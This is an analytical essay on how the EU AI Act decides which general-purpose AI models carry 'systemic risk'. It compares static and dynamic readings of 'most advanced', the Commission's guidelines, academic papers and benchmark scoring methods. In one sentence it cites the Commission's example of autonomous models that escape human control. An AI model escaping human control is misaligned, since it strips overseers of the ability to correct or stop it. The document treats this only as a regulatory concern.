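# Static and dynamic readings of "systemic risk" classification for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

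## How the AI Act decides which general-purpose models carry systemic risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence and applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in 2021 as a law about AI systems, with stricter rules for riskier ones. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, added a separate chapter for the large models underneath products such as chatbots. According to *AI Act* (2025), an overview from the European Parliament's research service, the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, but general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

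The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models divides them into two tiers. Every provider (roughly, whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market) must provide some documentation. Providers of the most capable models must do much more, because the law treats those models as carrying "systemic risk". Models are placed in the upper tier by comparison with "the most advanced" models, but the Act gives no date for that comparison. The best models of one year look ordinary a year or two later, so whether a model belongs in the upper tier can depend on which date is used.

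### Three definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines the three relevant terms in consecutive points. Point (63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do many different kinds of task, and can be integrated into a variety of other companies' systems and applications. A typical example is a language model that drafts letters, writes code and answers tax questions, and that other firms build into their own products. The definition applies regardless of how the provider markets the model, but it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before market release.

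The Act's recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add a rough guide to size. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and learned from a large amount of data without human labelling. A billion parameters is small by current standards, so the category is wide.

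Point (64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is a relative test, with no list of tasks that a model has to perform and no score that it has to reach. Anyone applying it first needs a comparison group, meaning the set of models that count as the most advanced, and a capability bar, meaning the lowest level of capability that still counts as matching them. A model can qualify by equalling the group without beating any model in it. The number of users, the price and the purpose of the model play no part in this test.

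Point (65) defines systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general ..." and sets two more conditions. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to things like health, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which in practice means from the model to the products that companies build on it, and then to the people who use them. The Commission's examples are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and autonomous models that escape human control.

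Point (65) depends on point (64). A model without high-impact capabilities has no risk specific to them, and therefore no systemic risk. Point (64) does not depend on point (65), because an assessor can determine whether capabilities are high-impact without asking whether they are dangerous. Taken literally, the definitions have an odd result. If the threshold for high-impact capabilities rose above a model's capabilities, the danger it posed would no longer fit the definition of systemic risk, even if the model remained exactly as useful to someone planning a biological attack as it was on the day of its release.

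### Two routes into the class

In the European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, Article 51(1) sets two conditions. A model that meets either one is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model, for short).

Under the first condition, in Article 51(1)(a), a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. Assessors are to establish this with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Article 51 names no particular benchmark. Recital 111, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also leaves the choice open but sets a demanding standard, that benchmarks and thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

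Article 51(2) also presumes, without requiring any tests, that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The provider can still argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class.

A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores each as a whole number of fixed length scaled by a power of a fixed base, much as 3.14 can be written as 314 × 10^-2. The threshold is 10^25, or ten trillion trillion, of these operations in training. The Commission, citing a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of a training run that size at tens of millions of euros.

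Under the second route, in point (b), the Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of experts that supports its work under the Act. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). The criteria, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used for training, and the model's types of input and output. The Commission's questions and answers also mention the number of users, how easily the model scales, and its access to tools.

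A designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). That point refers to high-impact capabilities, which are defined by comparison with the most advanced models. Designation therefore relies on the same undated comparison, though more loosely, since an equivalent impact can substitute for equivalent capability.

The Commission interprets this loose wording broadly. It says in its questions and answers that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through many steps). This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65) on its own, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The two provisions are consistent only if a large enough impact can substitute for capability, which is probably what the legislators meant.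 The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the steps that follow, from a provider's notification to a possible reassessment of a designated model.

### What a provider has at stake

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the lower tier of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

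Providers of systemic-risk models owe all of this plus the four duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether those risks come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
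- They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A death counts as a serious incident, as does serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- They must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it depends on, with adequate cybersecurity.

Incident tracking and cybersecurity make little sense as one-off exercises. A provider has to keep paying for them while its model is classified as carrying systemic risk, so it cares whether an old model can ever lose that classification.

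Classification also removes an exemption from the first two duties in Article 53, which concern documentation. The exemption normally covers providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the learned parameters) and information on its architecture and use. The practical effect probably extends beyond documentation. Once anyone can download the weights, the provider has much less control over what people do with the model, and the Commission notes that providers may therefore need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before an open release.

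Another exemption covers companies that use their own models purely internally. Such a company ordinarily does not count as having placed its model on the market, provided that the internal processes are not essential to any product or service for outsiders and do not affect people's rights. According to the Commission's questions and answers, this exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models either.

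Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one for turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The maximum is the same for every provider of a general-purpose AI model, but providers of models with systemic risk have more duties they can be fined for breaking.

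### Four possible dates, and the 2026 amendments

Suppose that "the most advanced" means the most advanced as of some fixed day. The Act's own timetable offers four candidates.

| Date | Event | Why someone might fix the comparison here |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2024 | Adoption of the Act | These were the models the legislators could have had in mind |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | The definition became law |
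| 2 August 2025 | The rules on models begin to apply | Providers first owed the duties in Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins | The Commission could first impose fines on providers of models |

The last of the four dates is the weakest anchor because the Commission's power to enforce the rules changed then, but the meaning of the definitions did not. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, summarised the change: from that day the Commission could evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The other three dates are all defensible, but they would produce different comparison groups, since more than a year separates the first from the third. A static reading is therefore incomplete until someone picks a date. Article 111(3) further complicates the choice for older models, because it contains special rules for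 those already on the market before 2 August 2025.

The EU had an opportunity to close the gap when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's client briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Much of the law concerns other parts of the Act. It postpones the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and changes who supervises which systems.

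It did not change the classification of models. In Article 3 it rewrote the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions of company size, but it left points (63), (64) and (65) as they were in 2024. It also left Articles 51 and 52, Annex XIII and the start date of the rules on models unchanged.

The amendments come closest to systemic-risk classification in Article 97, which governs delegated acts. These are binding measures the Commission can use to change specified parts of a law when that law gives it the power to do so. The new text restates that the Commission can change the thresholds in Article 51 and the criteria in Annex XIII in this way for five years from 1 August 2024, and that this power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

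The legislators rewrote the definition of "safety component" because, they explained, the old one lacked "the necessary clarity" for providers to work out whether an AI system qualified. The same complaint fits Article 3(64) at least as well, but they left that definition unchanged. This doesn't show that they found it clear or preferred one reading of it, since they were mainly trying to fix the rules on high-risk systems before those took effect on 2 August 2026. The amendments therefore supply no fifth date, and the 2024 wording of Article 3(64) is still in force.

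### The missing date

Articles 3(64), 3(65) and 51(1) give no date, so the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models could be those on record in 2024, when a particular provider releases its model, or today. In its questions and answers, the Commission interprets "most advanced" as the most advanced "at any given point in time", but the definition does not contain those words.

On the static reading, which fixes the capability bar in mid-2024, a model released in spring 2024 that was then as capable as any on the market still has high-impact capabilities in December 2026, no matter how far newer models have surpassed it. On the dynamic reading, the comparison group and the capability bar move as more capable models appear, so the same unchanged model may by then have fallen below the bar and might drop out of the class.

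## What the static and dynamic readings claim, and what the text supports

The dispute over "most advanced" involves two questions that both sides tend to treat as one. The first is whether the capability bar rises for new models, so that a model launched in December 2026 must match the best models of 2026, not just those of 2024, to be classified as posing systemic risk. The second is whether anyone reassesses a model already classified once better ones have appeared. The bar for new models could rise while older models stayed in the class, just as a university can raise its entry requirements without expelling the students it admitted under the old ones.

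Invented numbers help keep the two questions apart. Suppose a single 100-point test measured capability perfectly. Model A came out in mid-2024 and scored 60, when 58 was enough to count among the most advanced models. Model B comes out in December 2026 and scores 70. By then the best models score in the nineties, and a threshold that had risen with them would be 85. B is more capable than A, yet under one reading of the Act, A is a systemic-risk model and B isn't.

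### The case for a fixed or nearly fixed bar

Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) give the most detailed defence of the static reading in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, a draft dated 19 September 2025. They first describe a dynamic reading, in which "most advanced" refers to a constantly updated set of models, perhaps the top five in the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between competing answers. They reject this as unworkable and prefer to tie the phrase to a reference point, which they do in two different ways.

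One possible reference point is the date the Act was enacted, which the draft puts in August 2024 (when the Act entered into force, not when it was adopted). The most advanced models are then those that were most advanced at that time. In the example, the bar stays at 58 permanently, and A and B are both systemic-risk models.

The other is a level of capability that remains "relatively fixed over time". It may rise slightly to account for fundamental shifts in technology, but not so much that models leave the class just because other companies have published better ones. Hacker and colleagues don't say who would decide that a shift was fundamental, or how large an increase would still be slight. They also don't say what happens to a model that only just qualified before an increase. If the level rises from 58 to 62, model A, which scores 60, falls below it. They would presumably keep A in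 the class, since their proposal is meant to prevent such exits. But then A stays in because of a rule against measuring it again, and under that rule the level could rise to 85 without removing A either.

The draft takes the distinction from Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a journal article published online in December 2025 and mainly about companies that modify other companies' models. Hacker and Holweg worry that a purely dynamic test could release older models from the extra duties while many people still relied on them, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 after GPT-4o arrived or the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 after Llama 4. Their preferred alternative has the same two forms as the draft's: August 2024, or a threshold that may "incrementally increase".

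They argue more emphatically, though, that regulators and courts should follow the static approach, because no other reading is compatible with the Act's risk-based framework. Their passage on systemic risk doesn't discuss the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which reject that approach. The passage may predate the guidelines, since a neighbouring one still uses a compute figure of 10^22 for general-purpose models, which the Commission proposed in its consultation and raised to 10^23 in the final text. The draft with Kasirzadeh and Edwards does mention the guidelines and concedes that the Commission rejects a static interpretation, but defends one anyway.

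Most of the objections in these two papers are to re-measurement. The objections are that models would drop off the list although their risks had not changed, neglected older models would lose supervision just when they needed it, and a competitor's release could upset a provider's compliance plans. The first two can happen only if someone removes the classification from a model that already has it, which a rising threshold alone doesn't do. The third mostly depends on such removal too, although a provider with a model still in training would also want to know what the threshold will be when training finishes.

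The papers contain one argument against the rising bar itself, which is that it would leave the compute presumption with almost no effect. The draft adds another, based on the code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with their duties. According to Hacker and colleagues, membership of the class can stay fixed because the code can adapt the duties as risks change.

This shows that a fixed class would be workable, but not that the legislators chose one. The European Commission said in a December 2024 questions-and-answers page that the code should not update the criteria or thresholds for classification, but that other instruments, such as delegated acts, could. The Act therefore has separate mechanisms for adapting the duties and the class, which counts against the view that the legislators chose a fixed class.

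### What the Commission has committed itself to

The Commission's most dynamic wording is also on that page. It refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time" and says that a model belongs in the class if it is one of the most advanced "at that point in time". It adds that the models in the class "may change over time" because the state of the art evolves and society may adapt to increasingly advanced models.

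The remark about adaptation is the closest the Commission has come to saying that models can leave the systemic-risk class. If people and institutions learn to cope with a capability, it becomes less dangerous, so adaptation is a reason to remove models from the class and hardly ever a reason to add them. But the sentence is ambiguous, because the list of systemic-risk models also "changes over time" if the Commission only ever adds to it. The page describes no procedure for removing a model because others have overtaken it.

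Seven months later, the European Commission used more careful wording in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which discuss the meaning of "most advanced" in two consecutive paragraphs. In paragraph 38, the Commission says it expects the level for high-impact capabilities to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve" and does not understand the term as "a fixed level of capabilities".

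So the bar rises for new models, which rules out a bar fixed in August 2024. It is less clear whether this also rules out a nearly fixed bar, because the Commission doesn't say how fast the bar rises, and one that rises by a point or two a year is not strictly fixed. But the Commission's reason is that capabilities increase, and it would be odd to give that reason and then let the bar fall further behind those capabilities every year.

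Paragraph 39 supplies the missing date, at least for rebuttal, the procedure in which a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold argues that the model should not be in the class. The Commission says there that it will assess whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Neither paragraph says that a later release by another company removes the status from a model that already has it.

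Together, the two paragraphs suggest a middle position, called the "notification-date reading" here (the Commission doesn't use the term). The bar moves, but each model is measured against it only once, when its provider notifies the Commission, and the result stands. Model A stays in the class because it cleared the 2024 bar. There is a good argument for keeping Model B out, since it is at 70 against a bar of 85.

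The Commission has never stated this as a general rule. Paragraph 39 applies only when a provider contests the classification. Otherwise, a model above the compute threshold is presumed to belong to the class, and nobody compares it with other models. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission seems to assume that the status lasts. Providers must continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks for each model "throughout its entire lifecycle", which begins with the main training run and includes any later development of the model by the same provider. If a rival's launch could end the classification, these duties would often end partway through the lifecycle, and the Commission would probably have said so.

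A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold, and the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. Notification can therefore come long before the model exists. Because the comparison uses the notification date, the Commission then compares forecasts of the future model, including forecast benchmark scores, with the models available on that date.

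Suppose B's provider notified in January 2026 with a forecast of 70, when the bar was 68. B qualified on that date, although it would have missed the bar by 15 points at its release in December. As long as the best models keep improving, an earlier comparison date means a lower bar, so comparing models on the notification date includes some that a comparison on the release date would leave out.

The guidelines don't bind providers or courts. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission repeats in its FAQ on the guidelines. The guidelines matter because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

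The Commission also promised to review the guidelines as technology and markets develop, but there is no good evidence that it has changed these paragraphs. Its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the publication date as 18 July 2025 and had no newer version on 1 May 2026. A client note by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose AI rules to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, since the day and month match the 2025 publication.

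Applying the four positions to models A and B gives the following results. "In" and "out" refer only to the test in Article 3(64). The Commission could still designate a model that fails this test, and a provider above the compute threshold would still have to argue that its model does not present systemic risk.

| Position | Bar in December 2026 | Model A (2024, scores 60) | Model B (2026, scores 70) | Who holds it |
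|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar fixed in August 2024 | 58 | In | In | Hacker and colleagues in their 2025 draft, and Hacker and Holweg, as one acceptable form |
| Nearly fixed bar with slight increases | 62, say | In, unless someone measures it again | In | The same two papers, as the other acceptable form |
| Moving bar with continual re-measurement | 85 | Out | Out | Neither paper defends it. The European Commission came nearest in its 2024 questions and answers |
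| Notification-date reading | 85 | In | Out | The European Commission in its 2025 guidelines, by implication |

The last row shows the odd result mentioned earlier, where the weaker model carries the extra duties and the stronger one may not. The notification-date reading avoids sudden exits, but only by applying different standards to models of different ages.

### "Recorded", "exceed" and "has"

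If a case reached the EU Court, the judges would start from the Court's own method of interpretation, not the Commission's guidelines. The Court set out that method in *CILFIT* (case 283/81), its 1982 judgment on when national courts must refer questions of EU law to it. All language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so a court has to compare them. It must then place each provision in its context and read it in the light of EU law as a whole, the law's objectives and its "state of evolution" on the date when the provision is to be applied. That phrase refers to the evolution of the law, not of the technology, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it weighs somewhat against the idea that the meaning of an undated provision is fixed on the day it is adopted.

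The word "recorded" in Article 3(64) looks most like a clue, but it fits both readings. A supporter of the static reading could say that a record is something that already exists, so the legislators in 2024 were pointing to the records of 2024. However, records are added to over time, and in December 2026 the word applies equally well to the record of what the best models of 2026 can do.

The French and German versions do little to settle the question, since neither adds a date or an equivalent of "current". The French uses *enregistrées*, which is effectively the same as "recorded". The German uses *festgestellten*, roughly "established" or "found", which suggests slightly more strongly that somebody has carried out an assessment.

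The phrase "match or exceed" seems to have been written with new models in mind. A model can match the best model in a group that includes it, but it can't exceed it, so "exceed" can only apply if the comparison group is older than the model under assessment. That is true when the Commission compares a new model with those that already exist. It is also true under a fixed date, where every later model is compared with the models of August 2024. It is not true when the Commission compares an old model with everything released since. The wording doesn't exclude such re-measurement, however, because an old model could in theory still match the newer ones.

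A provider that wants its old model out of the class has a better argument from the present tense in Article 51(1), under which a model qualifies if it "has" high-impact capabilities. If the bar has moved to 85, A does not have them today, even if it did in 2024, and no article provides that the classification continues once the condition is no longer met. The Commission's guidelines specify that the status begins when the model meets the condition, but they give no general point at which it ends.

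Under Article 52(5), the provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it. Providers would have less need for this procedure if the classification lapsed automatically whenever the frontier moved. But the procedure covers only designated models, and a provider could argue the reverse, that the legislators wrote no exit procedure for other models because they thought the present tense was enough. The text of the Act therefore gives almost no guidance on re-measurement.

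The Act's wording gives more support to a rising bar, because it sets no date for the comparison. The legislators did set a date elsewhere in the rules on models, with the cut-off of 2 August 2025 in Article 111(3). Undated standards in EU law also tend to change over time. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to take account of "the state of the art" when they secure personal data. That requirement would be of little use if it meant the state of the art in 2016, when the EU adopted the law.

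The comparison is limited because data security is a continuing duty, which suits an updated standard, while Article 3(64) helps decide a status, which a lawmaker could sensibly want decided once. This difference bears on whether to re-measure a model, but it gives no reason to judge a 2026 model by 2024 standards.

### The date in recital 111

One provision, recital 111, does tie the classification to a date. It first repeats the definition of high-impact capabilities, again with no date. Two sentences later, it describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities, according to the state of the art "at the time of entry into force" of the Act. It then calls for an initial compute threshold, which should be adjusted over time to reflect technological and industrial changes.

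A supporter of the static reading can correctly point out that the threshold in this passage was set from the standpoint of August 2024 and was meant to catch the leading models of that period. But the date applies only to the statement that compute is a good approximation of capabilities, not to the capabilities themselves. The drafters left it out of the sentence about capabilities in the same paragraph, which suggests they didn't want it there.

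In the recital, the legislators name algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the compute threshold. The first reason fits the static reading, in which the capability bar is fixed, as well as it fits the dynamic reading, in which the bar moves. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so the threshold may need to fall for the bar to stay where it is. For example, if a score of 58 once took 10^25 operations and now takes 10^24, a regulator who wants to keep the bar at 58 has to cut the threshold to a tenth.

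More efficient chips, by contrast, make each operation cheaper but don't change the number of operations needed to reach 58. If the capability bar were fixed, better chips would be no reason to change the threshold. If the bar moves, they are a reason, because cheaper operations let developers train larger models, which advances the frontier until the old threshold no longer separates the leading models from the rest. This argument is weak on its own, since the legislators may have listed both kinds of progress without considering which way each one pushes the threshold.

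Article 51(3) supports the dynamic reading, since its stated aim in adjusting the thresholds is that they continue to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission described the same aim in its questions and answers as making sure the threshold keeps singling out the most advanced models as the state of the art evolves. A threshold with that purpose has to follow the frontier. A regulator who lowered it only to hold capability at the 2024 level would eventually capture many ordinary models.

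The text gives the static reading some support. The Commission adjusts the threshold by delegated act, so it stays fixed between acts. Hacker and Holweg rely on this when they describe the threshold as fixed even though it is adaptable in general, and they are right that the legislators did not design it to change with every product launch. But this supports a threshold that changes in steps, not one that stays close to its August 2024 level, because each adjustment is supposed to catch up with the state of the art.

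The static reading gets stronger support from recital 110, where the legislators say that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. If risk depends on a model's capabilities and not on its rank, a model that scores 60 is as dangerous when other models score 90 as it was when they scored 60. This is why Hacker and his co-authors think a dynamic test measures the wrong thing. It is a serious argument about the Act's purpose, but it conflicts with the definition, which uses the relative term "most advanced" where it could have described a level of capability.

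### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "most advanced" entered the Act late. The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 set out duties for all providers of what were then called foundation models, with no upper tier for the most capable ones. That tier emerged during the negotiations that autumn. When the Council announced the political agreement in December, its press release still described the models in the tier as ones with complexity, capabilities and performance "well above the average". That test is also relative and also doesn't specify when the comparison is made, but it is much easier to meet than one that requires matching the leading models.

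A few weeks later, Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, asked whether the agreement's approach to these models departed from the original, risk-based proposal. It did depart in how it decided which models belong in the upper tier, since the test no longer depended mainly on what people use the AI for.

The eventual wording of Article 3(64) is very close to the British government's definition of "frontier AI". In the autumn of 2023, while preparing for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government defined the term as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, similarly defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing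 models".

The resemblance to the British text is probably not a coincidence, although it doesn't prove that the EU's negotiators copied it. If they did, they dropped "today's" and replaced "present in" with "recorded in", which changes the test from what the leading models can do to what somebody has documented.

The second change, the removal of "today's", doesn't show which reading the negotiators had in mind. Keeping the word would have given the static reading some support, since "today" in a law of 2024 could mean 2024, and the negotiators may have removed it to reject that meaning. But a competent drafter would have deleted it under either reading, because it is ambiguous in a law that courts will apply for decades. It might mean the day of adoption or the day on which someone reads the law. The word works in a policy paper because the reader can see when the government published it.

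The earlier definitions are more useful as evidence of what the phrase was for. Governments and companies in 2023 wanted a name for the most advanced models, including ones nobody had built yet. Under the company definition, for example, a model counted only if it exceeded everything in existence. The set of models covered by such a label has to change as the technology advances. The definitions don't specify whether a model keeps the label once it falls behind the frontier, because the concern in 2023 was with the next generation of models.

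### How far the text goes

The evidence for a bar that rises with new models is fairly strong. The definition is relative and has no date, the one date in recital 111 applies to something else, the thresholds are meant to reflect the state of the art, and the phrase comes from definitions of a moving frontier. A court that wanted to fix the bar in August 2024 would have to read into the definition a date that the legislators used elsewhere but left out here.

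There is much less evidence on re-measurement. The present tense in Article 51(1) favours it. The word "exceed", the duties that apply throughout a model's lifecycle, and the timing of notification at the start of a model's life count against it. On balance, the notification-date reading fits the current Act best, and it is compatible with everything the Commission wrote in 2025. But this reading is an inference, because no article explicitly limits a model to one measurement against the bar. A provider with an expensive old model could reasonably argue that it should be measured again.

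Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) no longer defend the static reading in the version of *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* revised for a conference in June 2026. They removed the section comparing the two interpretations, possibly for length, since they also reduced five worked examples to three. But the remaining text has changed too. They still complain of a "moving target problem", in which new models cause former frontier models to lose their classification while the risks stay the same, but they now present this as an effect of the Act's focus on the most advanced models and offer no alternative reading that would prevent it. They also describe the definition as "tied to the current model frontier".

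The revised paper examines the words "specific to" in the definition of systemic risk more closely. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings. The risk could be one that only the most advanced models create, one that is markedly greater in those models than in others, or one that merely arises from capabilities that those models have and weaker models may share. They would like the text to be more open, but they conclude that the second meaning prevails. On that reading, a risk that is high in absolute terms does not count as systemic if it is about as high in less advanced models. This makes the definition of systemic risk relative as well, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's status depends only on its own properties.

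They now want the EU to change the law by dropping the restriction to the most advanced models and stating separately which models are subject to the duties in Article 55. Their suggested criteria for that list include a minimum benchmark score and release after a specified date. Either would add to the Act the kind of fixed reference point that the 2025 draft had tried to find there.

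## Measuring "most advanced" with benchmarks

The perfect 100-point test that gave models A and B their scores does not exist, so a regulator applying Article 3(64) has to build a substitute out of real benchmarks and decide which score is high enough. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not do this. A provider that contests its classification can submit evidence such as benchmark results, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, describes the criteria for such a challenge as qualitative and discretionary. More detail may take a while. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reported in February that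 the Commission had given work on systemic-risk criteria a low priority for the year.

### Ranking the models

The simplest test is a ranking like the one in Hacker and colleagues' account of the dynamic reading. The top five models in the Chatbot Arena form the comparison group, and any model that matches them is classified as having systemic risk.

Arena ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic first in March 2026 with a rating of 1,503, just ahead of xAI on 1,495 and Google on 1,494. OpenAI had 1,481, Alibaba 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. If the rule counts one model per company, Alibaba takes fifth place and DeepSeek misses it by 25 points. Under the usual Elo formula, users prefer Alibaba's model to DeepSeek's in about 54% of direct comparisons, which is a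 weak basis for giving one company the duties in Article 55 and sparing the other. They prefer Anthropic's model to xAI's in 51%.

Arena votes also measure what people like, which isn't always the same as capability. In Epoch AI's table of results up to August 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini (at its high setting) and Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, both have an Arena rating of 1,363. On GPQA-diamond, a set of questions that can each take a human expert more than half an hour, o3-mini scored 77% and Gemma scored 43%.

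A regulator could avoid that problem by ranking models on an index of many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the near-ties would remain. In Epoch AI's table from late May 2026, three OpenAI models and two Google models have the top five scores. Claude Opus 4.7 misses fifth place by 0.13 points, a gap much smaller than Epoch's uncertainty range for it, which runs from about 153 to 164. Two of the three OpenAI models are versions of GPT-5.5, so under this rule a company could push a rival off the list by releasing another variant of its own model.

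The word "match" in Article 3(64) helps a little. A sensible regulator would say that a model matches the fifth-placed one if nobody can reliably tell them apart. Whether the list has five places or eight would then hardly matter. The classification would depend on how large a difference must be to count, which a ranking does not specify.

Hacker and colleagues also note that if progress plateaus and capabilities converge, it becomes unclear which models are the most advanced. If a dozen models were equally capable, a strict top-five rule would still pick only five of them. A looser rule would admit all twelve, so the class would grow during the plateau even on the dynamic reading.

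Some models lead in some fields and trail in others. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, so whether it matches the most advanced models depends on which of the 35 the regulator uses. An earlier version, Kimi K2.5, scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 on Epoch's index, but a commenter in the forum discussion *How far behind are open models* noted that Grok 4 did better on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The Act doesn't specify whether a model has to match the leaders in every field, in most or in only one.

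A ranking is of limited use for the static reading. It can identify the five best models of August 2024, but it does not establish the level of capability that a regulator needs to decide whether a model from 2026 reaches it.

### From several benchmarks to one score

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) replaces the ranking with a score. Its method measures high-impact capabilities once somebody has chosen a reference model. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote the proposal as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and the report carries a notice that its contents are not the Commission's position. They leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

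The regulator first chooses the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want ones that researchers generally accept, that test general abilities or add a missing one, and that the public can obtain. Cost matters too. As a rough guide, a benchmark is too expensive if a run costs more than $1,000 or if one skilled person needs more than three days to set it up and run it. They suggest six benchmarks and work through an example with four:

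- MMLU-Pro, which tests broad knowledge with ten answer options per question
- GPQA-diamond, the expert-level questions mentioned above
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of the five levels in a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks

The other two, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, test models as agents on software and machine-learning work.

They then ran 33 models on the four benchmarks and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's four results to one number. Each model is a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is its score on the first principal component, which the authors interpret as general capability.

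Before the analysis they put the benchmarks on a common scale, so that a test with widely spread results doesn't dominate. For each benchmark *i*, they subtract the 33 models' average result *m* and divide by a scale factor *s*. The analysis supplies a weight *c* for each benchmark, and a model with results *x* gets

Score = the sum over all benchmarks of *cᵢ* × (*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*) / *sᵢ*

Since the averages, scale factors and weights stay the same for every new model, the authors can multiply this out into a formula that anyone can use:

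Score = (MMLU-Pro × 2.60) + (GPQA-diamond × 3.27) + (MATH-level-5 × 2.30) + (HumanEval × 1.98) − 5.25

Results are entered as fractions, so 75% is 0.75. A model with exactly average results scores zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier, but this mostly reflects the scale of its results. After adjustment for scale, each of the four benchmarks contributes between 23% and 26% of the total weight.

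Finally, the regulator picks a reference model on the border of the class and uses its score as the threshold. The paper uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, only as an illustration. It says the enforcement authority should choose the model based on legal, policy and risk considerations. The method therefore works equally well with a fixed threshold or one updated twice a year, and the dispute between the static and dynamic readings is about who replaces the reference model, and when.

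The paper proposes starting with the tests that take the least effort to run. In its example, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is ruled out immediately, and the next cut-offs are 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass all three would take the agent tests, which require more effort. The paper also offers a simpler version of the whole method, a weighted average between 0 and 1, and suggests that it would lose very little accuracy.

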